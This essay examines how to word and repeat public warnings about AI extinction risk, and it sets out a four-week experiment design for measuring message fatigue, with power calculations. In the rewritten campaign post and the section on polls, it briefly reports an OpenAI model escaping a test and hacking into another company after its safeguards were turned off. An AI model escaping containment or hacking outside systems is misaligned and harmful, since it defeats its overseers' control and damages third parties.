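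People who believe AI companies want to frighten them into buying something may ignore even a sincere warning. Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, makes the best case for this suspicion in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that a technology that seems powerful enough to end civilisation will also seem able to handle everyday tasks like answering email. Anthropic and OpenAI both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, so they benefit if investors think their technology is the most powerful in history. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising.

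Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls such warnings a well-tried way to build hype and influence regulation, and says they terrorise the public. After she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, she heard from many anxious people, and from others who couldn't see why an industry would claim to be working toward human extinction. Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but thinks flashy alarm can become a kind of salesmanship.

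The sales pitch theory would be stronger with evidence that warnings attract money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. In that case, warnings and investment would rise together even if no one had invested because of a warning. The pitch could also backfire, since customers might not want to buy from a company that says its product could kill them.

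A warning's success depends on whether the audience suspects a sales pitch. Executives' warnings didn't convince the conservatives in Engagious's first round, which fits this explanation, though the conservatives might also have disliked those three men or distrusted Silicon Valley.

A fair test of whether the speaker matters would show different people the same warning from a chief executive, a former employee and a scientist with no stake in AI. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) instead used different quotations and hid the speakers' names. In its survey of almost 6,200 Americans, 60% of voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment". Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has created. The result suggests that calls for care are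 more popular than praise for AI, but it can't show how much the pope's name would add, and none of the quotations was about extinction. Toscano and Stone wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes attempts to stop American states from regulating AI.

The idea that warnings work better from people who have nothing to sell is sensible, but it is conjecture. A journalist can easily mention that a speaker owns shares in an AI company or has given up a job at one. Readers may then discount the warning, but they will know their reason for doing so.

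### Give people something to do

Frightening health messages work better when they tell people that a response would help. This hasn't been tested for extinction warnings, but Engagious found that participants supported six specific policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophe, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" but were more open to particular rules. Some liberals liked the rules but doubted that anyone would enforce them properly, so they might need evidence that a rule would work more than another reason to be afraid.

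The advice on how to word a request is less clear. Vaccination research found that less controlling language caused less message fatigue, which suggests inviting people to act instead of ordering them to. Shreedhar (2026) tested social media messages with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and the paper's title, *Tell, don't ask*, recommends the reverse. People who follow a protest group may accept instructions that would irritate other people.

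### Hope and humour

The case for including hope in AI warnings comes from research on climate messages, and it is weak because hopeful climate messages had almost no average effect on engagement. Promising that AI will make life wonderful is also unlikely to help. When Engagious tested an optimistic script that opposed the case for safety rules, participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy.

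The advice to use humour is conjecture. The closest thing to evidence is that the August groups started talking about *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* after hearing a scripted admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Engagious thinks this gave them a familiar reference point, but Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make people put AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains. Similarly, a joke might persuade Ruth to leave the radio on for another minute but also convince her that the speaker isn't really worried.

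### How often, and to whom?

No experiment has established how many AI extinction warnings are too many, so any rule such as "once a month" is conjecture. Experiments on other subjects suggest that repetition works better on people who already agree than on people who don't. If newcomers also respond more strongly, as they did at Harvard, a campaign may do better to send its next warning to new people than to email the same list again.

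Some campaigns pay popular video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science channel, that drew 1.8 million views. By comparison, all the videos on one advocacy group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, though view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

New listeners will have different objections to a warning. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked people why they rejected the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. The most common answer was that other problems mattered more. The next most common, from 23.4%, was that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 8.8% said that people would keep AI under control. A longer argument about probability might help persuade those who doubt that AI would cause extinction,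 but it probably wouldn't persuade someone who accepts the risk and thinks climate change is more urgent.

Political audiences differ too. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that American rules wouldn't bind China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Asking them to support only an American law wouldn't have addressed their objection. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, produced with the Minderoo Foundation and based partly on a YouGov survey, claims that some language about AI appeals to supporters of both Reform and the Greens, two British parties that agree on very little. That is useful for a campaign about AI policy, but it doesn't show that both groups would accept the same warning about extinction.

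Extinction may be a better opening with members of parliament than with the public. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at ControlAI used the risk of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. The team could meet them in person and answer questions, which isn't possible with a petition. So the low scores in public message tests don't mean everyone should stop talking about extinction.

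### One warning, rewritten

Suppose a campaigner in the same state as Dan, the bus driver, has drafted this post:

A top Anthropic scientist says there's a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and his company has no plan to control superintelligence. AI has already gone rogue and started hacking. This needs to be stopped before it's too late.

Its main factual claim is that Hubinger gave this estimate and said Anthropic didn't yet have such a plan. The rewritten version keeps both parts:

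> Evan Hubinger leads research on keeping AI under control at Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This is his own judgment, and other researchers' estimates range from almost zero to 99%. He also said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This year an OpenAI model got out of a test and hacked into another company. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test and left a route to the internet open by mistake. The incident shows that a leading company can fail to contain even a weaker system, though it doesn't prove that Hubinger is right. Next month our legislature will vote on a bill requiring independent safety tests for the most powerful AI. Calls from voters saved a similar bill last year. If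 you support this one, you can call your representative at the number below.

The table explains each change and grades the evidence for it.

| Change | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names Hubinger and explains what Anthropic does | Readers can judge his expertise and his possible motives | Conjecture |
| Keeps "more than 10%" and adds the range of other estimates | Readers learn that experts disagree | Giving a probability is borrowed from weather research; adding the range is conjecture |
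| Dates the estimate | "Within a decade" would be misleading if people shared the post in 2030 | Conjecture, based on false-alarm research |
| Replaces "gone rogue" with what happened, including the missing safeguards | A real incident makes the danger more plausible, and the details keep it honest | The incident was tested on AI in focus groups; the added details were not |
| Asks for one call and mentions last year's success | People have a reason to think that acting would help | Borrowed from health research |
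| Drops "WAKE UP" and "You must" | Less controlling language may cause less fatigue | Borrowed from vaccination research |

The new version is much longer, and many people scrolling on a phone won't finish it. A campaigner with room for only a few sentences could keep the first paragraph and the request. Leaving out the incident makes the warning somewhat less persuasive, but describing it without mentioning the safeguards would be misleading.

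### Should accuracy give way to persuasion?

A scientist might object that if the danger is real, her job is to describe it correctly, and it isn't her fault if people would rather hear about jobs. Choosing words for their effect can also lead to choosing facts for their effect. Replacing "killing everyone" with "serious harm" in the rewritten post would probably win more signatures, but readers would no longer learn what Hubinger said.

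The objection is right about cases like that, and it also applies to people more pessimistic than Hubinger. If Soares thinks extinction is nearly certain once someone builds superintelligence, he shouldn't say 10% just to sound more reasonable. An editor who finds his view extreme can report it accurately and add that most AI researchers give much lower estimates.

Leading with jobs or children is harder to judge. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that people who first care about nearer harms will support rules, such as independent testing, that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A campaigner who worries about both can honestly start with either. But if she doesn't care about jobs and mentions extinction only after people have joined, they will have good reason to feel used. Such a campaign might also stall, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit, after winning something like parental controls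 for chatbots, which would do very little to prevent extinction.

The objection goes too far if it means that scientists shouldn't think about their audience at all. Every warning leaves something out, and a correct one that nobody understands doesn't inform anyone. Naming the speaker, explaining the figure and adding a phone number made the campaigner's post more useful without changing what Hubinger said.

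## How to test whether repetition is causing fatigue

A one-off experiment can compare two versions of a warning, but it can't detect fatigue, which would take weeks or months to build up. The survey at Soares's Harvard talk measured the effect of a single evening, and the attendees who knew the subject well had chosen to read about it.

Opinion polls cover a long enough period, but too much else changes between polls. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought in September 2026 that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be chance. If it was real, Jacob Coxon's resignation or the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company might have caused it. The poll also can't show whether concern would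 have risen further if nobody had been tired of the subject. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear many warnings or few.

### Studies to copy

Researchers studying climate and health messages have already tried most parts of such a study. *Fanning the flames or burning out?* (Skurka, Myrick and Yang, 2023) reports two experiments with threatening messages about climate change. In the first, people read a different alarming news story on each of three days, and their fear didn't fade. In the second, people saw headlines in the form of tweets for seven days. Their fear rose and then levelled off after about six exposures, but their belief that they could do something kept growing, even though the headlines offered no solutions.

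Very threatening and mildly threatening climate headlines produced the same changes over time. In Penn State's *Doom-and-gloom climate news may scare but also encourage audiences*, Skurka suggests that simply mentioning climate change brings back feelings people already have about it. If mentioning AI has the same effect, researchers who sent only gloomy messages might think the gloom caused a reaction that any AI story would have produced.

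*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* is a better model for varying the number of messages. Its 2,588 participants received either one or three persuasive messages about climate change. Three messages persuaded people no more than one did, but the effect faded more slowly, with a durability after one week of 83% for three messages and 32% for one. After eight weeks the difference had gone, only 6–8% of people remained persuaded, and there was no sign of a backlash. The effect of a warning evidently fades even when nobody is tired of it, so falling concern is evidence of fatigue only if it falls further among people who received more warnings.

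The content of the messages matters as well as their number. For *What Leads to Audience Issue Fatigue?*, Gurr and Metag surveyed the same people three times about Brexit and compared their answers with the news coverage. Repeated information made people wearier of the issue, but a negative tone and heavier exposure did not. Gurr and Metag didn't control what people saw, so this is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment. But it suggests that eight warnings making the same point would be more tiring than eight that each contain something new.

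### A four-week experiment

Suppose a university team invites American adults to join a study of news habits. The team randomly assigns each person to one of six groups and sends everyone two messages a week for four weeks.

| Content of the AI messages | Few | Many |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction warning with nothing to do | 1 message | 8 messages |
| Extinction warning with a feasible response | 1 message | 8 messages |
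| Neutral news about AI | 1 message | 8 messages |

People who get only one AI message first receive seven on unrelated subjects, such as gardening, so everyone gets eight messages, ending with one about AI. Pillai and colleagues also used filler headlines when they texted people about corporate misdeeds. They rotated the headlines so that the one shown only once varied from person to person. The team should rotate its warnings too, because one unusually good or bad warning could otherwise distort the result.

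The eight warnings come from different people but make much the same point. The feasible response is to call a legislator about a bill requiring independent safety tests, and warnings that include it also give a reason to think that calls work. The other warnings include background of the same length instead. A neutral message might describe a museum that uses AI to read old letters.

The team pays people to read each message and answer an easy question about it, because otherwise those most tired of the warnings would not read all eight. A few days after the last message, it sends everyone a link to another extinction warning and tells them that opening it is optional and unpaid. The main result is how many people open the link. This measures what people do, while news surveys rely on them to report their own avoidance. Two days later, the team sends a link to an AI story that contains new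 information, which will help show whether people are tired of the subject or just familiar with the warnings.

A questionnaire comes after both links so that it can't influence them. It includes the message fatigue scale and questions on how likely and how worrying people think the danger is, whether anything would reduce it, and which policies they support. Skurka and Keating concluded that researchers need to distinguish the scale's two dimensions, so the team should report people's opinion of the messages separately from how worn out they feel.

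The action should require people to give something up. For example, the team could give everyone a $5 bonus and let them donate any of it to a campaign for AI safety tests, using the same description of the campaign for all six groups. A month later, the team would repeat the links, the questionnaire and the offer to see whether any fatigue has worn off.

Before the first message, the team also asks about politics and trust in scientists. Harvard Chan School reports that in So and Song's experiment, repetition had opposite effects depending on people's attitude to scientific authority. YouGov found different trends among liberals and conservatives. An overall result of "no change" could therefore mean that one group tuned out while another became more interested.

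The team should publish its main outcome in advance, so that it can't pick out whichever of several results happens to look significant.

### How many people?

Suppose 30% of people open the link after one warning, and the team wants to detect a fall to 25% after eight. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of people in each group is:

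n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two opening rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level (two-sided) and 0.84 from the 80% power.

1. Square the first bracket: 2.80² = 7.84.
2. Add the variation in the two groups: 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.3975.
3. Square the difference: 0.05² = 0.0025.
4. Combine them: 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250 people per group.
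5. Allow for a quarter of them dropping out: 1,250 / 0.75 ≈ 1,670.

The 30% is a guess, so the team should run a small pilot first. The size of the fall matters even more.

| Fall in opening | People per group | If a quarter drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | 290 | 390 |
| 30% to 25% | 1,250 | 1,670 |
| 30% to 28% | 8,070 | 10,760 |

It takes more people to show that a feasible response removes the fall. The team then has to compare two differences, a fall from 30% to 25% without a response and no fall (30% both times) with one. The variation in all four groups adds up:

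n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875 + 0.21 + 0.21) / 0.0025 ≈ 2,560 people per group

The same number of people would be enough to show that eight gloomy messages reduce opening while eight neutral ones don't. With six groups and a quarter of people dropping out, the team would need to recruit about 20,500 people. Pillai and colleagues paid each participant up to $10, so payments at that rate could reach $205,000. A team with less money could recruit about 3,340 people and send one warning to half of them and eight to the other half, using only warnings without a response. That would show whether repeated warnings put people off, but not whether the gloom caused this.

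A dropout rate of a quarter may also be too optimistic. Pillai and colleagues lost 30% of their second batch of recruits in about two weeks. Ma (2024), in *Framing Climate Change*, assigned 750 people to an experiment with six climate messages, three days apart, and only 333 finished. At Ma's rate, the team would need to recruit about 2,800 people per group just to detect the fall from 30% to 25%.

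If the team finds no significant difference, that doesn't mean there is no fatigue. With 1,250 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is about three and a half percentage points, so the team could easily miss a real fall of two points.

### Five ways to get the wrong answer

The people most tired of AI warnings may leave the study, which can hide the effect of repetition. Suppose researchers send one warning to 1,000 people and eight to another 1,000, then send a link to everyone still taking part. In the one-warning group, 800 people stay and 240 open the link. In the eight-warning group, 650 stay and 195 open it. In both groups, 30% of those who stayed opened the link, so repetition looks harmless. But as a share of everyone who started, 24% opened it in the one-warning group and only 19.5% in the eight-warning group. A higher dropout rate among people who received eight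 warnings is a sign of this problem. Researchers should send the link even to people who have stopped replying, and calculate the results using everyone they assigned to each group.

Dropout might explain an odd result in Li and Shen's survey about vaccine messages, where people who had seen more messages by the first survey reported less fatigue in the second. Only 305 of the 601 people answered the second survey, and the most fatigued may have been among those who didn't. Pillai and colleagues invited people to the final survey only if they had replied to at least half the texts. This did little harm to their study, because they compared each person's responses to new and repeated headlines. A fatigue study with the same rule could exclude the most fatigued people.

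Concern may already be too high to measure properly. After the Harvard talk, for example, 96% of respondents agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, according to Kestin and Soares. When nearly everyone gives the highest answer, further warnings can't raise the average much, and someone whose worry drops from extreme to strong may still tick the same box. If this is happening, answers will bunch at the top in every group, even before the first message. A scale from 0 to 100 leaves more room for answers to change, as does asking people to rank AI against other problems.

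Another mistake is to compare people by how many warnings they say they have seen. Heavy news users will have seen the most, and they will probably also open the most AI stories because they were already interested. Repetition will then seem to increase interest. If the number of warnings people report predicts how many stories they open but their randomly assigned group doesn't, self-selection is the likely reason. Comparing the groups as they were originally assigned avoids this problem.

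News from outside the study can still weaken the comparison. In the September poll, Reuters found that 69% of Americans had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The experiment would therefore test the effect of eight warnings beyond those that participants had already seen. The team can spread its starting dates over several months, so that news of another resignation like Coxon's doesn't reach every participant in the same week of the study.

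Participants who receive eight messages about AI killing everyone may also guess the study's purpose, and some will then say they are tired because they think the researchers want to hear it. High fatigue scores with no change in how often participants open the messages are a sign of this, especially among people who can describe the purpose when the team asks at the end.

In *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed Japanese adults a message about hand sanitiser once or twice. They used an unrelated questionnaire to hide the study's purpose and excluded anyone who guessed it. Repetition had no significant effect, but only 326 of the 521 participants remained after this and other exclusions. They also excluded people who couldn't say what the message was about, but asked this only of those who saw it twice, which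 may have left that group more attentive than the other. Excluding people who guess the purpose could cause a similar problem in an AI study, because more of them will be in the groups that receive eight warnings. It would be safer to keep them in the main analysis and check whether the result changes without them.

### What different results would mean

The open rate could fall from 30% to 25% for at least four reasons. The table gives invented results for the extinction warnings without a response. Each row after the first shows one possible outcome of eight warnings.

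| Result | Opens another warning | Opens an AI story with real news | Feels worn out (1–7) | Concern (0–100) | Thinks something would help (0–100) | Donates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one warning | 30% | 30% | 3.0 | 60 | 45 | 12% |
| After eight: fatigue | 25% | 25% | 4.1 | 60 | 45 | 12% |
| After eight: disbelief | 25% | 25% | 3.1 | 48 | 45 | 8% |
| After eight: helplessness | 25% | 25% | 3.1 | 61 | 33 | 7% |
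| After eight: familiarity | 25% | 30% | 3.0 | 60 | 45 | 12% |

In the fatigue row, people feel worn out and avoid even AI stories that contain new information. They are still as concerned as before and donate as much, like Ruth, who switches off the radio but signs the petition. The stronger claim, that tired people stop caring or acting, would have some support if concern or donations had also fallen and the people who felt most worn out accounted for most of the fall.

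People who disbelieve the warnings become less concerned without becoming very weary. People who feel helpless remain concerned but no longer think anything would help. If helplessness is the problem, the opening rate should also stay near 30% in the groups that received a feasible response. People who are merely familiar with the argument skip another version of it but will read something new.

The groups that received neutral messages show whether the gloomy tone matters. If eight cheerful or dull stories about AI also lower the open rate by five points, people are probably tired of AI as a subject, and making the warnings less frightening wouldn't help.

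Real results will be messier, partly because some people will be tired of the warnings and others unconvinced by them. Some will also say they are worn out because they never believed the warnings. Random assignment should put about the same number of these people in each group, so they can't easily explain a difference between the group that saw one warning and the group that saw eight.

### Cheaper checks

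Editors and campaigners could use figures they already have to check whether more people unsubscribe in the two days after an extinction warning than after other emails, and whether the number grows with each warning a person has received. They could also compare completion rates (the share of readers who reach the end) for articles of similar length, which can reveal people who open a warning out of habit and then give up.

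The open rate for a whole mailing list can be misleading because it rises when people who ignore the emails leave. If 400 of 1,000 subscribers open an email, the rate is 40%. If 200 of the others then leave and the same 400 people open the next email, the rate is 50%, and the campaign seems more popular. It is better to follow everyone who joined in a particular month and keep those who leave in the total. Some email programs open messages automatically, so clicks on a link are a more reliable measure than opens.

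A campaign with 2,500 subscribers has enough people for a simple experiment. For a month, it could send extinction warnings to a random half of the list and emails on other subjects to the rest, then send everyone the same warning. The result would apply only to the campaign's subscribers, who are probably more patient with warnings than most people.

Researchers can also use the warnings of September 2026 to study the public, but only with people interviewed beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions the same panel of AI experts, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and members of the public. In mid-2026, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them about the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute sometimes repeats questions, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update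 Their AI Timelines* describes asking again about AI's impact on society by 2040, a question from the panel's first round in summer 2025. If it asked about catastrophe again, researchers could see whether the same people's estimates had changed since Coxon's post.

Those estimates would measure concern rather than attention, and people who keep answering surveys about AI are unlikely to be the most tired of it. A panel designed to detect fatigue would also include questions about how many warnings people had noticed before September and whether they still read new ones. Researchers could then compare people who had followed the subject since 2023 with people who first heard of it that September. The first group chose to follow it, so the comparison would be weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, but it would at least show whether that group's interest had declined.

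The later interviews have to repeat the earlier questions exactly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys about AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can, including 37% in a recent Pew survey. If a panel added a middle answer after September, some people would seem to have become less worried about AI even though only the questionnaire had changed.
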